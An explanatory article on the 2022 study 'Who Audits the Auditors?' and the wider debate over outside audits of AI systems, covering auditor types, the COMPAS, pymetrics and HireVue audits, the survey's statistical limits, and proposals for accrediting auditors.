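# "Who Audits the Auditors?": the 2022 study of algorithmic auditing and the debate over outside audits of AI

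## What an algorithmic audit is, and how the 2022 study was done

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, is an evaluation of an AI system against stated criteria. The auditor gives the findings to the company or agency whose system was audited (the auditee), to the public, or to an authority such as a regulator or a court. The criteria often concern bias against particular groups, but can also cover accuracy, security, consent to the use of personal data, working conditions or energy use. Auditors have examined software that recognises faces, ranks job applicants and estimates how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend.

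*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, examines the people who carry out algorithmic audits. The three presented it in Seoul that June at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. By then a company could announce that its software had passed an audit, and outsiders had little way to find out what the auditor had examined or by what standard. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warned that such claims might make harm worse because they were so hard to verify.

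Companies used the word "audit" for very different exercises. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), three sellers of recruiting software describe what they call an AI audit. Pymetrics had computer scientists test its engineering, HireVue hired consultancies to assess bias and validity, and Humanly had an outside vendor check its chatbot's vocabulary for problematic language. Jacob Appel of the auditing firm ORCAA said in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* that an audit was whatever the chosen auditor happened to offer. Lawmakers were beginning to demand audits anyway. New York City, for example, passed a law on hiring tools in 2021.

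### First-, second- and third-party auditors

Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify auditors by their relationship to the organization being audited, because that relationship largely determines what an auditor can see and what they stand to lose.

In a first-party audit, employees audit their own company's systems. They can usually access the code, the data and the colleagues who built the system, and they are well placed to get faults fixed. Microsoft, Google, Twitter and other large technology companies had teams for this by 2022. But the employer controls the findings, and outsiders rarely see them or learn whether anyone acted on them. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, an article on access for auditors, Raji adds that internal audits typically happen before a system goes into use and tend to serve the intended customer, such as a police department, more than the communities the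 system will affect.

The study cites Amazon as an occasional exception to this secrecy. The company made headlines in 2018 for dropping a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The exception is weak because Amazon never announced the finding, as Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, points out in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. A Reuters reporter uncovered the finding some years later.

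A contractor carries out a second-party audit. The auditor's access depends on what the client agrees to, and the auditor needs to keep winning clients. Engler argues that this financial dependence can undermine an audit's value to the public. Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often lost work because a lawyer feared the audit would find a problem the company could not fix, and the company would then lose "plausible deniability". Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits because the client insisted on reviewing them before publication.

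In the study's strict sense, third-party auditors have no contract with the organization they audit. They include journalists, academics, civil society groups and some regulators. They choose their own targets and owe them no confidentiality, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues credit them with much of the public's awareness of algorithmic harm. They don't have access to the code, so they have to infer how a system behaves from its output, and Raji told The Markup that auditors in this position risk breaking computer access laws. Their incentive is to publish findings that will withstand criticism. One journalist in the study gives the target all the data and code from the audit, reasoning that nobody has a stronger motive to find the mistakes.

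Companies and legislators often call an auditor a "third party" when they mean only that the auditor works for a different organization. In *Industry leadership*, HireVue executive Zuloaga (2021) counted ORCAA among the "third-parties" HireVue was committed to working with, although HireVue was ORCAA's client. "Outside auditor" is a safer term for anyone who is not an employee of the audited organization, regardless of who pays for the audit.

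### Three audits

The study's example of a third-party audit is the 2016 analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe and used mainly by judges, predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to ProPublica's account of its method, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, its journalists compared the predictions for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was far more likely to label black defendants high-risk than white defendants. It also more often rated white defendants who did reoffend as low-risk.

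The case also shows how limited an outside auditor's access can be. Defendants' scores came from 137 questions, but according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe gave the reporters only the basics of its formula and withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's conclusion, arguing that the tool was unbiased because it classified black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica replied that things looked very different to the people the tool had wrongly classified as future criminals. Both statements can be true, because a score can be wrong equally often about two groups while tending to overestimate risk for one and underestimate it for the other. The two sides disagreed about which criterion to use for bias, a choice every audit has to make.

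A later recheck, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found an error in how the journalists had built their dataset. The error raised the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, compared with a corrected rate of 36.2%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which the finding about race depends. Anyone could do this recheck because the data were public, unlike the data from either of the hiring audits the study describes.

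In the first of these, a team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Applicants play twelve games, and a model compares their play with that of a client's best current employees. The company promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment guidelines. Under this rule, the lowest group's pass rate divided by the highest group's should be at least 0.8. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, which satisfies the rule.

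Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues report in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the source code applied the rule as pymetrics described, and that the models did not take race or gender as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by corrupting the training data, and failed. However, the software would not have stopped a pymetrics data scientist from releasing a model without checking it. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors thought reasonable.

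The two parties had set the audit's limits beforehand. The auditors agreed not to question the four-fifths rule itself or test combined groups such as black men or Asian women. They also did not ask whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, a question they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists.

Wilson and colleagues disclosed that pymetrics paid for their work. The university received the money as a grant before the auditors delivered any findings. They kept their tests secret from the company and retained the right to publish unfavourable results after giving it 30 days to fix any problem. They called the exercise a "cooperative audit" because, they said, they were neither employees nor outsiders without privileged access. It was a second-party audit under the 2022 study's definitions.

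Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that members of the FAccT community objected in an open letter to pymetrics' marketing of a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" that the company had funded and its employees had co-authored. Other sources support this account but qualify the point about authorship. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the last author, chief executive Frida Polli. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, found the company advertising its product as "independently audited", and they cite a pymetrics post with "Third-Party Auditing" in its title. But according to a footnote in the conference paper, the company contributed only to the background, design and discussion, and the auditors' original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, has only Northeastern authors. Northeastern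 University's *Algorithm Audits* page has that report, lightly redacted, along with the contract and the budget.

The HireVue audit was much more limited. HireVue sells video interviews and tests for job applicants, and in 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product: ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, in which software scored webcam interviews and games on eight competencies and ranked the applicants. The auditors read HireVue's documentation. They asked its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the system could fail, then drew up lists of remedies with the company. According to VentureBeat, they did not analyse training data or code. They also relied on HireVue's own account of its progress on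 the remedies.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues, relying on Engler, write that critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. ORCAA wrote that "the assessments" worked as advertised on fairness and bias, but cautioned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In its January 2021 press release, HireVue (2021) changed "the assessments" to "[HireVue] assessments", which a reader could take to mean all of them, and called the case "a representative use case". The release did state that the audit concerned early-career hiring. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied mischaracterising anything, and its chief data scientist told The Markup that ORCAA had asked for the single use case and that it overlapped substantially with what most candidates encounter. The critics were still right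 about the word "representative", because it contradicts ORCAA's caution.

HireVue had some basis for telling The Markup that the report was public, since anyone could download it. But readers first had to agree not to share it, and Engler explained in a Fast Company article that January that this prevented him from quoting the passages he was criticising. Few readers of the press release would have seen ORCAA's caveats.

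Both hiring audits were second-party audits, but Engler judged the pymetrics audit far more thorough and suggested that, under clear standards, the HireVue exercise might not count as an audit. The label "second-party" shows who paid for an audit but not how much the auditor checked.

### Who did the study, and how

Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which does research and campaigns for accountable AI, and the League published the study as its own report. Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, was one of its research collaborators. Buolamwini and Raji had already worked as third-party auditors, auditing Amazon's Rekognition software for racial and gender bias without the company's involvement. Costanza-Chock was at Northeastern, the university that had audited pymetrics. The version of record names these three authors. The text that Costanza-Chock and colleagues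 posted online in October 2023 adds Emma Harvey of Cornell University and Martha Czernuszenko, an independent researcher.

"Who Audits the Auditors?" covers the methods and tools auditors use, the standards that are emerging and the obstacles auditors face. It also covers whether auditors examine harm to real people and whether they pay attention to harm incident reporting, a set procedure for recording harm a system causes once it is in use.

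The study began with a field scan, a systematic listing of who is active in a field. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some involvement in AI auditing, including advocates, academics and regulators as well as auditors. They then picked leading figures from this list for ten Zoom interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked every interviewee the same lead questions, with follow-ups where relevant, and let interviewees check their transcripts afterwards.

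Four of the interviews were with first-party auditors, four were with second-party auditors, one was with a journalist who does third-party audits, and one was with Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group. The interviewees included Polli, her chief scientist and O'Neil, so both hiring cases involve people who also supplied evidence for the study. Polli counts as a first-party auditor here because her company checks its own models.

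The researchers then used the interviews to shape a survey, which was open from 23 September to 29 October 2021. They first wrote to people on their list by email and on social media. Later they posted the link publicly and sent it to the Algorithmic Justice League's newsletter subscribers. They received 152 responses, 57 from the invited list and 95 through the public appeal.

Only 56 of the 152 respondents, or 37%, had worked on an audit of an AI system, and only they received the questions about how auditors work. Of these, 12 identified as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party and 11 as third-party. Those figures add up to 39, and respondents could choose more than one role, so at least 17 of the 56 chose none of the three labels. Across the whole sample, 96 respondents called themselves researchers and 65 advocates, again with overlap, and three were regulators.

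The survey was in English. Of the 152 respondents, 90 were in the United States, 18 in the European Union and 16 in the United Kingdom. Of the 56 with audit experience, 34 were in the United States, and only one each was in Africa, Asia and South America.

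## What the study found, what it recommended and how far its data reach

Auditors mostly devised their own methods. Only 7% of those surveyed, or three or four people, followed a standardised framework and set of tools. Another 38% used none of the ready-made tools the researchers listed, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which calculates measures of bias. Reid Blackman, chief executive of the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that such tools cannot settle a case because they express fairness as a number, and a system cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Someone still has to decide which measure suits the use. ProPublica and Northpointe had disagreed about which measure to choose.

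An internal audit lead at a social media company said there were "literally no standards". Without standards, auditors tended to check what they could measure. Of the 46 auditors who answered, 78% tested accuracy or fairness on sample data, and 78% checked the quality of the training data. Only 52% looked at the company's engineering process, and only 52% checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. About a quarter examined whistleblower protections.

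Most auditors (74%) said they tested fairness for more groups than the law protects. But age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half of the auditors said their audits covered. The researchers could not check the claim by 65% of auditors that they tested combined groups, such as black women, because so few supplied examples. Alex Vaughan, chief scientist at pymetrics, said clients had no legal duty to test very small groups, for which data are scarce. Polli, also of pymetrics, feared that correcting an algorithm for combined groups might itself break discrimination law.

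In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditors, nearly half of them concerned with standards, but the 35 practitioners they interviewed still wanted standards that were more consistent and better suited to particular uses. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that more than half the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor.

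### What auditors publish

The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to some documentation and four to results. Several said that agreements with clients prevented them from sharing anything.

These counts may be a little low, because the survey was anonymous and linking to a report would have identified the auditor. However, separate interviews gave similar results. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 auditors at 23 private organisations between April and August 2022 for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024). Almost every audit produced a technical report, but auditors wrote nearly all of them for the client's own staff, and publication remained "mostly hypothetical". The researchers recruited their own interviewees, so the agreement between the two studies is useful evidence.

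Costanza-Chock and colleagues also asked respondents to name the best auditors. O'Neil led with nine mentions, followed by Buolamwini, Raji and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru with six. Everyone named by more than one respondent had published an audit, and the researchers inferred that publishing does not reduce trust in an auditor. The inference is weak because people can only name auditors whose work they have heard of. Buolamwini and Raji were also running the survey, which had recruited partly through the League's newsletter. The researchers cite the HireVue report as O'Neil's published audit, although it came with a ban on sharing.

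### Power and access

The researchers gave auditors a list of things they might need for their work, and 43 marked the ones they lacked.

| Need | Auditors who lacked it (of 43) |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time | 28 |
| Power to require changes before the system goes into use | 23 |
| Power to require changes to engineering practices | 22 |
| Access to reports of harm made after deployment | 18 |
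| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 17 |
| Ability to publish an audit report | 16 |
| Ability to create an internal audit report | 16 |
| Access to people who deal with the system in the real world | 15 |
| Access to the system's technical inputs | 15 |
| Access to the people who build or deploy it | 10 |

Costanza-Chock and colleagues later write that 65% of auditors had neither a commitment from the auditee nor the power to require changes to products or engineering practices, but that figure (28 of 43) applies only to the commitment. At most 22 people (51%) can have lacked the commitment and both powers.

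Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee never made. This is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so an auditor whose client rejected one suggestion counts the same as an auditor whose client rejected them all. The researchers did not ask the companies why they had not made the changes.

Many audits never start. Auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited as one of their two biggest barriers, alongside cost. Whittaker, Liz O'Sullivan (by then chief executive of Parity) and an internal audit lead all gave the same reason O'Neil had given The Markup, which was that companies fear what an audit might find. In the survey, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure.

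No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, but 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors did. The researchers do not give the counts behind these percentages, but some can be worked out. Sixteen respondents identified as second-party auditors, and the only fraction with a denominator of 16 or less that rounds to 58% is 7/12. At most ten of the 11 third-party auditors answered, since half of 11 is not a whole number. The gap between first-party auditors and the rest is wide enough to take seriously, and the obvious cause is that first-party auditors work for the company they audit. The gap between second- and third-party auditors is so small that one different answer could have closed it.

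The journalist among the interviewees collected data by scraping websites and named the law as the biggest barrier. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. A federal court had ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act. But other courts disagreed about the act's reach, and the journalist still felt at risk.

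Ojewale and colleagues, who include Raji, heard similar complaints. One auditor told them that companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist in their study, however, preferred to analyse a system's outputs from outside, calling inside access a potential "trap" because it shows an auditor so little. *Access Denied* (2025) takes the opposite view and attributes many disputes over audit methods to poor access.

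### The people a system affects

Of 46 auditors, 19 (41%) called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two linked to documentation of doing so. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference, as the researchers acknowledge, but the interviews suggest that consultation often has little effect. One internal audit lead had watched workshops produce "lots of sticky notes" but had never seen the results reach a model or its code. Another said their company had met civil society groups but had fired people who opposed its contracts with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Schiff and colleagues also found that auditors dealt far more with technical and risk staff than with the public or vulnerable groups.

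Harm incident reporting was equally inconsistent. About 35% of the 46 auditors either did not know of the practice or left it out of their audits, and another 30% considered reports of harm but did not treat them as critical. In their discussion, Costanza-Chock and colleagues write that 65% of auditors consider the analysis of real-world harm important. That figure appears to include the 30% who did not treat it as critical, which would leave only about a third who did.

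### The six recommendations

Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted the law to require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo **independent audits against clear standards**. Voluntary auditing had left the decision to companies that often preferred not to know what an audit would find. Of the 152 respondents, 95% favoured a requirement, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all systems. Respondents ranked it first among 13 possible regulatory measures. On liability, 86% held both the seller of a tool and the client using it responsible for bias, which supports auditing both owners and operators.

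Respondents also split over whether the law should define an audit (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). O'Sullivan feared that a loose requirement would attract "disingenuous businesses" selling worthless audits, while O'Neil feared that legislators would write too narrow a definition. The researchers left the question open. Later evidence offers some support for O'Sullivan's worry. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines a standard for auditing software that interprets DNA evidence, along with five public audit reports. The standard left key concepts undefined and used vague language, so auditors could comply with it without achieving its purpose. A badly drafted legal definition could have the same defect.

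The researchers also called for **notice to people subject to algorithmic decisions**, which respondents ranked second. People cannot question a decision if they do not know that software made it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues added rights to opt out and to appeal, which went beyond the measure respondents had ranked. They pointed out that European data protection law already required notice but that organisations did not always comply, so they wanted auditors to check that notices and appeals worked in practice.

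The researchers base their case for **disclosure of key audit findings** on O'Neil's position as a contractor. She said she could not demand publication because clients "simply won't hire me". If the law required publication from everyone, clients could not avoid it by choosing a more discreet auditor. Of the 152 respondents, 82% wanted some form of mandatory disclosure, with 42% favouring release of the full code, methods and results and 39% only key metrics. The researchers asked for disclosure of key components, a minimum that both groups could probably accept. They did not decide who should see the findings. Restaurant inspection results are public, while only approved parties can consult the database of airline safety audits. Full publication might also help competitors or attackers.

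The study recommended more attention to real-world harm, including compulsory incident reporting by vendors and operators, with common standards, databases and a duty to respond. Respondents ranked incident reporting third. Eighteen auditors could not see reports of harm, which showed the need for it, but interviewees warned that a reporting channel achieves little by itself. One internal audit lead said their company already had a system that few people used. Polli said pymetrics accepted feedback from applicants but did not ask for it.

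**Involving the people most at risk** had less support among auditors, fewer than half of whom considered it critical. The researchers recommended it because they saw so little evidence of it in practice, though they admitted that it is expensive and difficult. Whittaker said that a town hall meeting was not enough and that auditors often had to travel to a community and spend time there.

The most contentious proposal was formal evaluation, and perhaps accreditation, of auditors. Seventy-five respondents, about half the sample, ranked accreditation last of the 13 measures. That shows low priority more than opposition, because even someone who favoured all 13 had to rank one last. Costanza-Chock and colleagues shared some of the doubts, including that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out the journalists, academics and community groups who had exposed harmful systems without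 credentials.

The researchers raised the idea of accrediting auditors anyway because many auditors distrusted their peers' work. O'Neil worried that technically skilled but naive auditors would not notice a client using a narrow audit to game the process. Other industries have bodies that vet their auditors, and the researchers suggested that a professional association, a public agency or an international standards body could do the same here. They worded the proposal cautiously and asked for investment in training and tools whether or not accreditation followed. Several of the ten experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that people still judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work.

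### How far the data reach

Of the 438 people the researchers invited, 57 responded, or about 13%. The other 95 responses came through social media and the Algorithmic Justice League's newsletter. On the page presenting the study, the League invites readers to subscribe and follow "the movement towards equitable and accountable AI". People who sign up for that probably favor regulation more than others who work with AI do. Professional auditors also stand to gain customers from a law that requires audits. Both points suggest that the survey overstates support for regulation in the wider field.

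Costanza-Chock and colleagues also attribute the 95% support for mandatory audits to "AI auditors". But the figure covers all 152 respondents, 96 of whom had never worked on an audit. Ojewale and colleagues repeat the mistake, describing the survey as one of "152 audit practitioners".

The mistake makes little difference to the finding on mandatory audits. If 95% of 152 people agreed, at most eight did not. Even if all eight were auditors, 48 of the 56 auditors (86%) would still have been in favour. By the same calculation, at least 86% of the 57 invited respondents were in favour, so the newsletter cannot have produced the majority. The views of the 381 people who ignored the invitation remain unknown.

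The claim that 82% of auditors favour disclosure is much less secure. Up to 28 respondents did not favour it, and if all of them were auditors, support among auditors would be only 50%. The true figure is probably higher, but the published totals are not enough to show this. The narrow splits are even less secure. The groups favouring full disclosure and key metrics differed by only about five people, and the two sides on defining audits in law differed by about ten. A different mailing list could easily have reversed either result.

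The sample is also small. Of the 43 auditors who listed their unmet needs, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the auditee. Even if the 43 had been a random sample of a large profession, the standard error would be the square root of 0.65 × 0.35 / 43, or about 0.073, giving a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points (1.96 × 0.073). The share in the whole profession could then plausibly be anywhere between 51% and 79%.

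That is the favourable case, because these auditors volunteered and a formula for random samples doesn't account for who chose to respond. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), lets researchers report a margin of error for a volunteer sample only if they explain the statistical model behind it.

Comparisons between kinds of auditor are the study's least reliable results. With only 11 third-party auditors, one changed answer moves a percentage by 9 points, or by more when fewer of them answered. For example, 74% of all respondents rejected the idea that an audit for bias can ignore a system's code and look only at outcomes, but 38% of third-party auditors did. Since at most 11 people answered, 38% must mean three out of eight, and two more rejections would have made it 63%.

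The auditors' reports of their own experience are more reliable, because even a biased sample can show that a problem exists. At least 28 people had worked without a commitment that the problems they found would be fixed, and many had seen a client ignore their advice. Ojewale and colleagues' interviews confirm the trouble with access, and Schiff and colleagues found the same shortage of public documentation among auditors they had recruited separately. How common each problem was across the profession in 2021 remains unknown, because nobody had a complete list of auditors to sample from.

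## Competing views on how to hold auditors to account

An audit is of little use to the public unless people have reason to trust the auditor. Without that trust, someone must also check the auditor, a problem the accounting scholar Michael Power called a "regress of mistrust". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) applies the phrase to AI auditors who keep their methods secret. Costanza-Chock and colleagues proposed formal evaluation of auditors but left open who should do it. Some writers want AI auditing to become a profession like accounting. Others have more trust in outsiders who have no contract with the companies they examine, and some legal scholars doubt that audit firms competing for clients can hold those clients to account.

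### A profession like financial auditing

Investors rely on a company's accounts partly because an outside accountant has checked them against published standards. Lam and colleagues want AI systems to be checked in the same way, in a "criterion audit". The auditor works from a public list of verifiable conditions, drawn from a law or standard, and decides whether a system meets all of them. Auditors would need standardised training and accreditation, and would have to publish at least part of the result.

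The auditor begins by learning what the system does and whether anyone has tested it for bias. The company then submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading internal messages or watching staff rerun a calculation. The published report states which criteria the system met and gives an overall outcome and a formal opinion.

Lam and colleagues prefer audits in which the company tests its own software and the auditor judges the tests. They argue that this is more efficient, and that auditors who run the tests themselves are badly placed to judge their own rigour. They concede that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

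Lam and colleagues worked out audit criteria for New York City's law on hiring tools, which required only ratios comparing how different groups fare. They added criteria on governance and risk because a ratio means little unless the auditor knows how the company produced it. Under these criteria, the company has to justify counting an interview, rather than a job, as success. It also has to show that whoever is responsible for addressing bias can get the product changed. If the company notes in its risk assessment that candidates on the first page of results are much more likely to get an interview, the auditor would check whether the ratios take this into account.

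All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that has performed audits this way since 2022, and they declare that they stand to gain if audits become more common. But they also write that almost nothing stops auditors from making their audits easy to pass, so companies can shop around for a favourable opinion. An auditing firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires may lose business.

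Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, extend the idea to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm without being released to the public. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do such an audit. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to a model.

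Brundage and colleagues also answer the question in the 2022 study's title, calling for an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US accounting firms. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that PCAOB inspections raised the quality of audits by prompting weaker firms to leave the market.

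Much of what Lam and colleagues propose agrees with the 2022 study, which also recommended independent audits against clear standards and disclosure of key findings. They differ on what counts as an audit. Lam and colleagues require formal access to the system, which would exclude ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the 2022 study's example of a third-party audit.

One objection to modeling AI audits on financial audits is that financial auditing has had two centuries to develop its independence rules and still failed to prevent the Enron scandal. Lam and colleagues accept that AI auditing lacks most of what makes the accounting model work, including agreed standards and a regulator that oversees auditors. Until those exist, the quality of a criterion audit depends on the firm that performs it.

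### Outsiders without a contract

Raji and colleagues begin with what outsiders have found. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them only after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit by Buolamwini and Gebru. NIST then found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

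Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other fields, from nursing homes to organic food. Every scheme gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outside auditors of AI usually get none, and the researchers call this lack of access the most significant vulnerability in AI auditing. Auditors who gather their own data run legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups.

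Raji and colleagues reject trade secrecy as a reason for refusing access, since auditors can examine a system without receiving a copy of it. In NIST's tests, for example, companies run their own models through a custom interface. Raji and colleagues also want a national incident reporting system to help auditors choose their targets, and professional standards that define when an auditor is safe from legal action. An auditor who sold a company's data to a competitor would lose their credentials.

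Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, make a similar case in Europe. EU law lets approved researchers request data from large online platforms, but not journalists or campaign groups, and the EU's AI Act gives none of the three access to AI systems. Hartmann and colleagues want all three to have access, arguing that auditors cannot learn enough from a system's answers to their queries.

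The 2022 study supports much of this. It calls for incident reporting and records a journalist's fear of prosecution under US computer law. But none of its six recommendations directly addresses that legal risk, even though Raji helped write both papers.

Brundage and colleagues reply that outsiders will miss too much. Developers may use some models only internally, and they withhold some safety details so that criminals cannot exploit those details. Incident reports are also biased. Raji and colleagues note that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about street conditions, so a complaints database could direct auditors away from some of the people most affected. Yearly checks also need auditors who will return, and academics and journalists tend to move on to other projects.

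These are good reasons not to rely on outsiders alone, but they don't justify threatening them with lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established good practice.

### Doubts about the audit market

Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, are much less hopeful. They studied EU and UK laws on online platforms, along with companies' lobbying and auditors' marketing, and concluded that lawmakers had handed the hard judgements to auditors without protecting those auditors from commercial pressure.

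EU law requires the largest platforms to commission a yearly outside audit, but each platform drafts the initial benchmarks for its own audit. An auditor who thinks the benchmarks need improvement can still give a "positive with comments" opinion. Terzis and colleagues expect platforms and auditors to set the industry's standards this way, with little outside input.

An auditor without the right technical knowledge can hire a subcontractor. The subcontractor has a reason to be lenient because it wants more work, and the lead auditor decides how much of its criticism reaches the report. Auditors need only offer "reasonable assurance", which has no firm definition, and they may leave out parts of the audit if they explain why they could not do them. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this clause to avoid the hardest questions, which could include a platform's effect on democratic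 processes.

Some observers expect the "Big Four" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, to benefit from laws requiring audits of algorithms. In 2017 these firms worked for 497 of the 500 companies in the S&P 500. A late addition to the EU rules allows a platform to hire the firm that already audits its accounts, and that firm might hesitate to fail a client's algorithms. Accounting firms have benefited from regulation before. William Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse co-wrote the accounting requirements in an 1868 British railway law, and their firms became major railway auditors.

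The choice of auditor also affects which risks get attention. Terzis and colleagues contrast METR, a non-profit that tests whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, with Fiddler, a company whose tool covers fairness, privacy and reliability. Both kinds of test are useful, but a company that can choose its auditor can also decide which problems the audit looks for.

Critics call one possible result **audit-washing**, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than anyone has shown it to be. Hartmann and colleagues see the risk mainly in second-party audits, because contractors may cater to their clients. But a company can do it without hiring anyone. Clearview AI claimed to be 100% accurate for all demographic groups under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). As Raji and colleagues point out, accuracy did not address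 the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs of faces. HireVue had likewise used a press release to present a narrow audit as covering more than ORCAA had examined. An independent auditor can't prevent this unless the public can also see what the auditor checked.

The worry has continued since the first wave of laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, covers proposals ranging from private certifiers to government approval before release, and warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

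The 2022 study contains some of the same doubts. O'Neil told the researchers that audits would not happen without pressure from regulators, lawsuits or bad publicity. Of the three, only bad publicity was then available, and only "sometimes", according to O'Neil. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still thought the law could provide that pressure, and asked regulators to make sure that audits led to changes.

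Terzis and colleagues based their predictions on legal texts and industry behaviour, not finished audits, so they show where auditors could cut corners but not how many do. They don't propose abandoning outside audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that without private auditors, the public would have to trust companies to check themselves or depend entirely on governments' expertise and speed. Raji and colleagues think a fully public inspection system is unlikely soon because agencies lack the staff.

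### Can a company choose and pay an independent auditor?

Nearly everyone in this debate says they want "third-party" audits, but they agree less than this suggests. Costanza-Chock and colleagues say New York City's law requires "mandatory third-party audits" of hiring tools, but by their own definition, an auditor hired by an employer to comply with that law is a second-party auditor. In *Outsider Oversight*, published the same year, Raji and colleagues cite the same law as an example of policymakers' focus on internal audits.

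Definitions vary just as much elsewhere.

| Source | Who counts as a third party or independent auditor | Can the auditee pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | Someone with no contract with the auditee | No, by the definition |
| Hartmann and colleagues | An organisation with no contract with the developer | No |
| Raji and colleagues | An "ostensibly independent" party engaged to do the audit | Yes |
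| Lam and colleagues | Someone with no contract, or with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest | Yes, with safeguards |
| Brundage and colleagues | An expert free from commercial or political influence | Yes, though they want alternatives explored urgently |

Raji and colleagues' example of a third-party audit is a human rights assessment that Facebook hired a non-profit to carry out. They reserve the word "external" for auditors who have no contract with the company. Companies also use "third-party" loosely. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, uses the term for assessments that its members arrange "where appropriate", so the developer decides whether to have one.

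Research from other fields mostly supports those who distrust auditors chosen by their clients. Studies that Raji and colleagues collected found that car owners who can pick their own inspector pick lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. In a randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them. Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or accreditation body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay.

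Their survey also partly supports the accounting model. The auditee chose and paid the auditor in six of the ten schemes they classed as third-party, including those for organic food, children's products and financial statements. All six required accreditation. Regulators in those fields evidently thought a company-paid auditor was acceptable if someone else vetted the auditor, although having a rule doesn't prove that it works.

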